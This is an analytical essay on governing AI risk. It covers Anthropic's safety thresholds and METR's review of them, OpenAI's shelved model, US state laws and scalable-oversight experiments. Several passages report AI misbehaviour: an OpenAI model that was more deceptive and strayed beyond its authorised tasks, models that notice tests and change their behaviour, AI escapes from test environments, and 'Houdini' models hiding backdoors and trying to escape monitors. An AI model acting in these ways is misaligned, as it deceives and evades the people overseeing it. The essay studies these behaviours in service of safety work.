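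OpenAI's leaders expect AI to do much of the field's research but think people can stay in charge. The Decoder reports that chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki expect that within a few years, research by AI will determine how fast the field moves, and that they have suggested an international body that could slow development. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agree that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", but EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* reports that they differ about the risks and safeguards.

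In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people should think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, not as something like a separate species. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan set out a fuller position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with answers that are easy to check and open-ended ones. Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks that are easy to check. When the researchers had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is an early result, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with better models.

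Kapoor and his co-authors also argue that institutions, more than AI's abilities, will limit how fast society changes. For example, drugs that an AI discovered quickly would still need years of clinical trials. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon cure nearly every disease, but it's less reassuring about deliberate harm, because an attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval. Rather than rely on delay alone, they want society to become better at withstanding attacks and accidents, which they call the most neglected defence.

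### When a company cannot rule a danger out

Anthropic released its AI model Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 could do this. It applied the safeguards because it could not clearly rule out the possibility, as it had been able to do for every earlier model.

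Under this approach, a company that wants to use the weaker safeguards has to show that its model lacks the dangerous ability. This is sensible when the precautions are a small burden compared with the possible harm. Anthropic's extra restrictions on use covered a narrow set of topics, so they would have inconvenienced few people if they proved unnecessary. Omitting them might have helped someone build a weapon if the model did have the ability.

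Tests can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails a test, the testers have learned only that they couldn't get it to succeed. More capable models also fail less often. Anthropic's best tests of automated research had stopped being informative by August 2026 because models did too well on them, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The evaluation group METR found the same trend in public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. If this continues, testers will eventually be unable to rule out dangerous abilities for almost every new model, and safety will depend on how well the safeguards work.

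Safeguards can also fail, so a cautious decision to apply them doesn't help much unless someone checks that they are working. The same blog post describes an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's *classifiers*, automatic filters that look for dangerous requests or answers. When Anthropic later noticed the gap, it raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

### A threshold met by expectation

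Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways a company can meet it. The first is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to doing this. The second is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

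The second way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" the doubling. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, the company told investors that it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the company had judged in a technical document that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

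Acting on a forecast makes sense because test scores show that research has sped up only after the research that produced them is over. Anthropic admitted on 2 November that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A rule that relied on observed results could therefore take effect too late.

However, outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The consequences of meeting the threshold are also fairly mild. The company's plans include closer monitoring of its own AI development, more security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and reports open to outside review. Anthropic makes stronger recommendations for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

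Anthropic also has a large financial interest in how it judges whether faster research calls for caution, because it is selling shares in itself. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered investors about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before costs. Mowshowitz (2026) read the first version of the filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that recursive self-improvement was the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. Investors may therefore read an announcement of faster research as good news, though this doesn't make the announcement wrong.

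### METR's assessment

METR, a nonprofit based in Berkeley, has had more access to Anthropic's evidence than other outsiders. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

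METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on *well-specified tasks*, whose goals are clear. Its main evidence was an index that combines the results of many tests. The answer depended a good deal on the method:

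| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR said the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

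*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress. If the pace has doubled, the remaining 20% means that progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

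METR's results don't contradict Kapoor and his co-authors, who agree that AI is advancing quickly on the kind of task METR mainly measured. The key question is whether progress on well-specified tasks will carry over to choosing good research questions and judging messy results. If it does, Mowshowitz's extrapolation becomes much more plausible. Otherwise, human researchers will continue to limit the pace of research, however fast AI writes the code.

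#### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and said it aimed to remove information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

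Anthropic's reason for the redactions is coherent, since publishing the methods behind rapid progress could make things worse if that progress is dangerous. But a company would also want to hide the same information for commercial reasons, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, so readers at least know that important evidence is missing. They still have to trust METR's reading of it.

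#### The August risk report

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public three months earlier, in its August 2026 risk report. The company had written that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read an unpublished version that was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic's central estimate in that version as just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

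Anthropic's statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading. The 1.5% difference was far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, and a reader would naturally have assumed a much larger gap. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

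This was METR's second complaint of the year about Anthropic's reasoning on this subject. In May METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report, which argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff, and METR thought the sample too small and the answers too coarse. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field.

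Some of that reassuring evidence became available only after Anthropic released the model. The safety argument in the February report was flawed, but its conclusion was apparently right, so the flaw did no harm. It would have mattered more with a more capable model, since the same survey might have produced the same result.

#### How independent are the reviewers?

The terms of METR's reviews have varied a lot. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an October 2026 review of a different part of the August report, on models that act against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. They describe the review as relatively lightweight because they saw only the company's internal report. They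 expected different terms for future work.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part in a pilot exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which METR examined the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

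### OpenAI's shelved model and its proposed limits

OpenAI dropped the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests showed that the model fell short of the company's standards for *alignment*, the extent to which a model does what its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, confirmed the reason. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

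OpenAI held the model back, at some commercial cost, because it failed the company's standard, and did not need to settle whether a deceptive model could cause a catastrophe. This is probably the clearest case so far of a developer acting on observed misbehaviour. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what the results meant, and outsiders can't easily judge whether its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was much better. A company can also keep using a model internally after cancelling its release, which is why METR examined internal use in its pilot exercise.

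On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

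A shared limit needs a shared measure, and a week earlier Pachocki had suggested *perplexity*, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has *N* words, and the model gave the words that actually appeared the probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on. Then

perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

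A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gave it one in four would have a perplexity of 4. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that different companies could calculate on the same text, but it doesn't measure danger. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how honest they are or how well they carry out long tasks. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made a related criticism on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He still published Anthropic's own figures and offered to cooperate.

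Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They said only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a duty to demonstrate safeguards before going further would constrain companies if somebody enforced it. But until someone else decides which safeguards are "sufficient", each company can decide for itself.

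### Where the law puts the burden

American law on these risks comes mainly from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers *catastrophic risk*, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes cases where a model helps with weapons of mass destruction or escapes its developer's control. California's legislators therefore required companies to plan for loss of control, although scientists had not agreed that it could happen on that scale.

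The duties are modest. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, but they don't need the state's permission to release a model. New York's similar RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

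| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Large developers must publish how they handle catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 | Large developers must undergo an independent audit every year |
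| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Leaked in October 2026; under revision | The government must show a court that catastrophe is imminent before it can block a model |
| Suit by Public Citizen and others | Filed in November 2026 | The plaintiffs must show that developers are breaking California's business laws |

The Illinois audits could make outside review routine instead of leaving it to companies' discretion. METR's experience suggests that the audits' value will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and publish. An auditor who had read only the public version of Anthropic's August report would have missed the company's doubts about whether it was below the threshold.

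The leaked bill would put the burden on the government. On 16 October, *Politico* published the text, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The leaked bill wouldn't require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough.

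Requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe would prevent officials from blocking useful products on a vague suspicion. But when the danger's very possibility is disputed, officials would first have to prove that the catastrophe could happen at all. Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, and it relied on a forecast to declare its research threshold met. Neither basis would come close to satisfying a court under this standard. The company would hold itself to a more cautious rule than the government could enforce against it or a less careful competitor.

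Companies also try to influence these laws in other ways. In Fortune (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's April proposals for auditing and incident reporting. He also pointed out that OpenAI executives were leading figures in a political fund that lobbies for rules the industry likes.

On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they cited warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. Those warnings make it awkward for the defendants to call the fear absurd, but they don't establish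 how likely the danger is. A judge who took them seriously would still have to decide whether stopping these five developers would reduce the danger.

### International panels

Governments have also asked scientists to assess the evidence but not to decide what to do about it. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the largest such effort. More than 100 experts contributed, and about 30 countries nominated advisers. The first edition, in January 2025, recorded that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The second edition, in February 2026, noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, which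 was also Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4.

Bengio and his colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". If governments act before the evidence is clear, they may impose rules that prove useless or harmful. If they wait, society may be unprepared when the danger appears. This describes the problem well but doesn't resolve it, since the right choice depends on how burdensome a particular precaution is and whether people could reverse the harm.

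The United Nations General Assembly set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel gives countries with no major AI company a say in how the science is assessed. However, it brings together existing research and has no power to inspect laboratories, so it can't demand the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

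## Whether the earlier reviews are a guide to AI

In May 2025 Max Tegmark urged AI companies to copy the safety calculation that physicists made before the first nuclear test. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had written with Nick Bostrom about the risk from colliders and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety. He wanted each company to calculate the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligence, a number he calls the *Compton constant*. His own estimate was 90%, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would have the political will to set global safety rules.

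The Compton constant is oddly named, since Bethe said Compton had made up his figure. Published versions of the figure also differ. Pearl Buck wrote three in a million, The Guardian gave one in three million, and the paper by Tegmark and his students gives three in 100,000, which is 90 times The Guardian's figure.

### How Tegmark's group would calculate it

That paper is by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. *Scalable oversight* means using weaker AI systems that people trust to supervise a stronger one that they don't. Engels and his co-authors treated it as a contest between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. They scored AI models in both roles with the Elo system, which ranks chess players. If the Guard's score is E<sub>G</sub> and the Houdini's is E<sub>H</sub>, the Guard's chance of winning is

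p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>)

Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard that is 400 points behind wins one time in eleven.

The models played four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue opposite sides of a question and tries to pick the right answer. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard looks for it. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a company, and another model decides what happens. The researchers then estimated how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots.

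Oversight can also work in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages with a 90% chance each would have an overall chance of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The table shows the results with the best number of stages when the final AI is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
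|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed at random in Debate would be right half the time, so even the best result is barely better than chance. Tegmark's figure of 90% is close to the failure rates in the last two games.

Engels and colleagues also point out that people may have to take this risk repeatedly. If each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control, the chance that none has escaped falls below half after seven, and if each has a 1% chance, it falls below half after 69.

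### Is it better founded than Compton's figure?

The games are clearly better than a made-up number in one way, because other researchers can rerun them, see which assumptions produced the answer and argue about those assumptions.

But the games differ greatly from a real attempt to escape oversight. The researchers instructed the Houdinis to resist oversight, so the results assume an AI that wants to escape. The chance that a real one would want to is unknown and isn't included, which makes the estimate look too high. Other simplifications could make it too low. Role-playing an escape is different from carrying one out, and many of the hidden backdoors were obvious to humans, whereas a real superintelligence might hide them much better. Failure rates also varied by game, from 48% to 91%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case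 of a leading AI company using these oversight methods in production, so the calculation may describe a safeguard that nobody ends up relying on.

Ord's formula for argument failure helps here too, though it now pulls the number down. Suppose a reader gives the model behind the 90% figure a one-in-five chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 10% if it isn't. Then

P(X) = (0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.26

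A reader who would otherwise have said 0.50 gets 0.58. Most of the difference between these readers comes from their beliefs before seeing the calculation, so the calculation can't do much to settle their disagreement.

An estimate of the chance of losing control of AI could still be useful without being accurate, if it is large. If losing control would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance means 80 million expected deaths. An estimate of 26% could be ten times too high, and the risk would still be far more than a regulator would accept for a reactor or an aircraft. A company that reported a risk of one in a million would have a much weaker case, because it would have to address the possibility of mistakes in its own reasoning, as the collider reviewers did.

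### How far apart the experts are

Engels and colleagues wanted a calculation partly because prominent researchers disagree so much. They report that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks loss of control is the default outcome of superintelligence. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers the chance negligible, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put it at 10% to 20%.

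Surveys show a similar spread. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median *superforecaster*, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Both exercises predate today's AI agents, so opinions may have changed.

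Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies society and industry, argues in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) that collecting such predictions gives no information about when or whether superhuman AI will arrive. He's right that a median of guesses isn't a measurement, but the surveys are good evidence that experts disagree. An outsider therefore can't defer to AI researchers in the way they could reasonably defer to the physicists who studied the LHC's black holes, nearly all of whom thought the machine was safe. The disagreement would, however, make it easy for Calogero's red team to find experts who really believe the project is dangerous.

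Some of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by caution. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes an argument between Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard over whether to keep the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret. Fermi thought the conservative approach was to play down the chance that it would work, while Szilard thought it was to assume that it would work and take precautions. Ord saw the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers thought it "conservative" to assume that progress would be no faster than expected, and safety experts thought it "conservative" to assume that progress would be faster.

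### What Ord takes from Trinity

Ord credits the physicists of 1942 with checking whether a bomb could ignite the air, a question other teams might have dismissed, but he criticizes the conditions in which they checked it. Secrecy ruled out outside review, so the calculation got less scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The scientists also wanted their country to have the bomb, and a handful of people in one country decided for everyone else that the checking had been good enough.

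He thinks the chance of a major mistake in such a calculation should be below 1%. He doubts that Los Alamos met that standard, since it spent much longer on Castle Bravo and still got it wrong. He would have appointed a red team to make the best case against going ahead, including the argument that even a small remaining chance of disaster was too much, and a separate group to work through the physics independently.

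*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* defends the physicists against Ord on the grounds that some of the best scientists of their generation did the calculations and went over them together. A reader can accept all of this and still agree with Ord. Bethe had good physical reasons to be certain that a bomb would not ignite the air, but a closed group of colleagues could have missed a mistake on a harder question.

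AI poses a harder question than the earlier hazards did, and the conditions for reviewing it are only partly better. Outsiders such as METR now see some of the evidence, but companies choose how much of it to publish. Ord warns against relying too heavily on the comparison with the atomic bomb, whose history he calls an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than a map.

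### Where AI differs

The physicists of 1946 could argue from accepted physics that the air wouldn't ignite. Reviewing AI is harder because no accepted theory of AI allows a similar argument. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) argues that part of the problem is permanent, because computability theory shows that no general method can predict what every possible program will do. This result also applies to phone software, which people have good reason to think won't cause a catastrophe. It rules out a single test that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove things about particular ones. It isn't obvious that they could do so for a system that keeps learning.

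Nature offers no equivalent of cosmic rays either, so reviewers can't set an empirical bound. This also makes their job harder.

AI should be easier to review because companies release one model after another, each somewhat more capable than the last, and can study what goes wrong before building the next. CERN could also raise its collision energy in steps, as Plaga suggested, but a harmless run at low energy would have revealed little about black holes that need a higher energy to form. AI systems have already deceived people and broken out of test environments in minor ways, which gives reviewers something to study. But a model too weak to defeat its overseers may behave well only because it is weak, in which case its good behaviour is poor evidence about how a stronger model would behave.

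Unlike gold nuclei, AI models can also notice when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. Noticing a test often seems to change what a model does, though it doesn't have to. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong writer cheema (2026), notes that in Anthropic's own audits, 43% of transcripts showed signs that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic gave little indication of how the choices changed, so a reader can't tell how far to discount the test results. This removes some of the advantage of developing AI in steps.

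#### When one refusal isn't enough

If CERN had decided against the LHC, nobody else would have built it, whereas several companies and countries are developing AI. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* argues that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have come several years later, probably in several countries at about the same time, and that pausing AI would likewise make little long-term difference.

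Having many developers makes it harder for a review to change what happens, though not harder to find out whether AI is dangerous. Ord describes the *unilateralist's curse*, in which anyone can go ahead alone, so the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone. One remedy is to pool the estimates and follow the median. In 1939 Fermi wanted to publish work on the chain reaction but accepted the majority's view when Szilard and Teller disagreed. Companies that calculated Tegmark's constant could likewise follow the median of their results, if they trusted one another's numbers.

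Whether competition is a reason to hurry depends on the danger. Ord points out that a German bomb could have ignited the atmosphere just as easily as an American one. If ignition had been likely, the Americans would have gained nothing by getting there first. The same is true of AI if superintelligence would escape anyone's control. But if a careful developer could keep control and a careless one couldn't, there is a real case for the careful one to stay ahead. A review that could establish which of these is true would be much more useful than one that gave only a single probability.

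#### The cost of stopping

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing you and your two closest relatives.

The example works because five minutes is worth so little. Advanced AI might bring much larger benefits. About 60 million people die each year, and if AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a delay of just over 13 years would result in as many deaths, on average, as a 1% chance of killing everyone. This calculation leaves out future generations, who would make extinction far worse, and assumes that the delay doesn't lower the risk. It also assumes benefits that nobody has shown AI can deliver. Reviewers of mirror life can recommend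 against it without knowing how dangerous it is, because society would lose so little by forgoing it. Reviewers of AI need a much better estimate of the probability of disaster, and they have no good way to make one.

Nobody has consulted most of the people whom a superintelligence would affect, and the same was true of the people whom the Trinity nuclear test could have affected.

### The argument from false alarms

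Neither colliders nor grey goo has destroyed the Earth, and some people conclude that fears about AI should be taken less seriously. Project Syndicate's *Apocalypse Not Now* counts the worry about the LHC's black holes among doomsday panics that draw attention and resources away from more important science. Some versions of the argument cite much older fears. *The Doomers Were Right* recalls fears that coffee shops would destroy the social order, and notes that LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee.

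Landau-Taylor makes a more careful case, based on a century of predictions that technology would end civilisation, for example through aerial bombing, overpopulation or nuclear winter. He thinks that each time, thinkers showed that a disaster was possible in principle, and then they or their followers treated it as imminent without good reason. When the disaster hadn't come after 20 or 30 years, the public lost interest. He thinks people are now making the same mistake with AI.

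The record of disputed hazards is much too short to support a large discount. Nobody has built a free-living nanomachine or a mirror bacterium, so the absence of harm from them is no evidence about what they would do. That leaves the bomb, the strangelets and the black holes. If one in ten fears of this kind were justified, the chance that all three would turn out to be false alarms is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

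So the record is what you'd expect even if the next such fear had a 10% chance of coming true. If half of them were justified, the chance would be only 12.5%, so the three cases do count against believing most predictions of doom. They count for less than that if the disaster would have left nobody to record it, as Tegmark and Bostrom argued about vacuum decay. (This doesn't apply to lesser disasters, which leave plenty of witnesses.)

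The fears also have almost nothing in common physically. A nuclear explosion doesn't set the atmosphere alight because burning air would lose heat too quickly, and the survival of old white dwarfs is evidence against dangerous black holes. These arguments are the reason to call the alarms false, and physicists had them, or early versions of them, before the experiments went ahead. Neither argument bears on whether people can control an AI system, so the same reassurance about AI would require an argument specific to AI.

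Some alarms also look false because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor counts industrial pollution among the failed apocalypses, but he explains that engineers developed air scrubbers and lined landfills, which most wealthy countries made industry use in the 1970s. Experts have also given false reassurance. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and Ord notes that Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next day.

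Landau-Taylor's complaint about timing is harder to dismiss, because proof that something could happen isn't evidence that it will happen soon. He wrote in Palladium in April 2026 that current technology didn't seem especially close to destroying civilisation. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed is some evidence against him, though faster progress doesn't have to end in disaster. Landau-Taylor also says that each prediction needs checking on its technical merits, which most people who use the false-alarm argument don't accept.

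### Stopping for any conceivable disaster

The opposite mistake is to treat every imaginable disaster as a reason to stop. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues that frightening stories win attention, that exaggerated fear leads to bad rules, and that such rules would hurt poorer people more than elites. In 1965 Arthur C. Clarke published a story in which the world's telephone network becomes conscious and takes over. Nobody could have proved that this wouldn't happen, and waiting for proof would have deprived billions of people of telephones.

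The German Constitutional Court's demand for a coherent chain of events that others can check is a reasonable way to separate Clarke's story from a warning that needs an answer. The concern that an AI system could get out of its developer's closed environment easily meets this test, because one already has. The further claim that an escaped system could resist every attempt to shut it down, and would then kill everyone, has several steps that nobody has yet been able to check. Landau-Taylor's demand for "a full argument which covers all of these steps" is fair for that claim, but it would be a poor reason to delay cheap precautions against the earlier steps, such as better monitoring, which are useful even if the last steps never happen.
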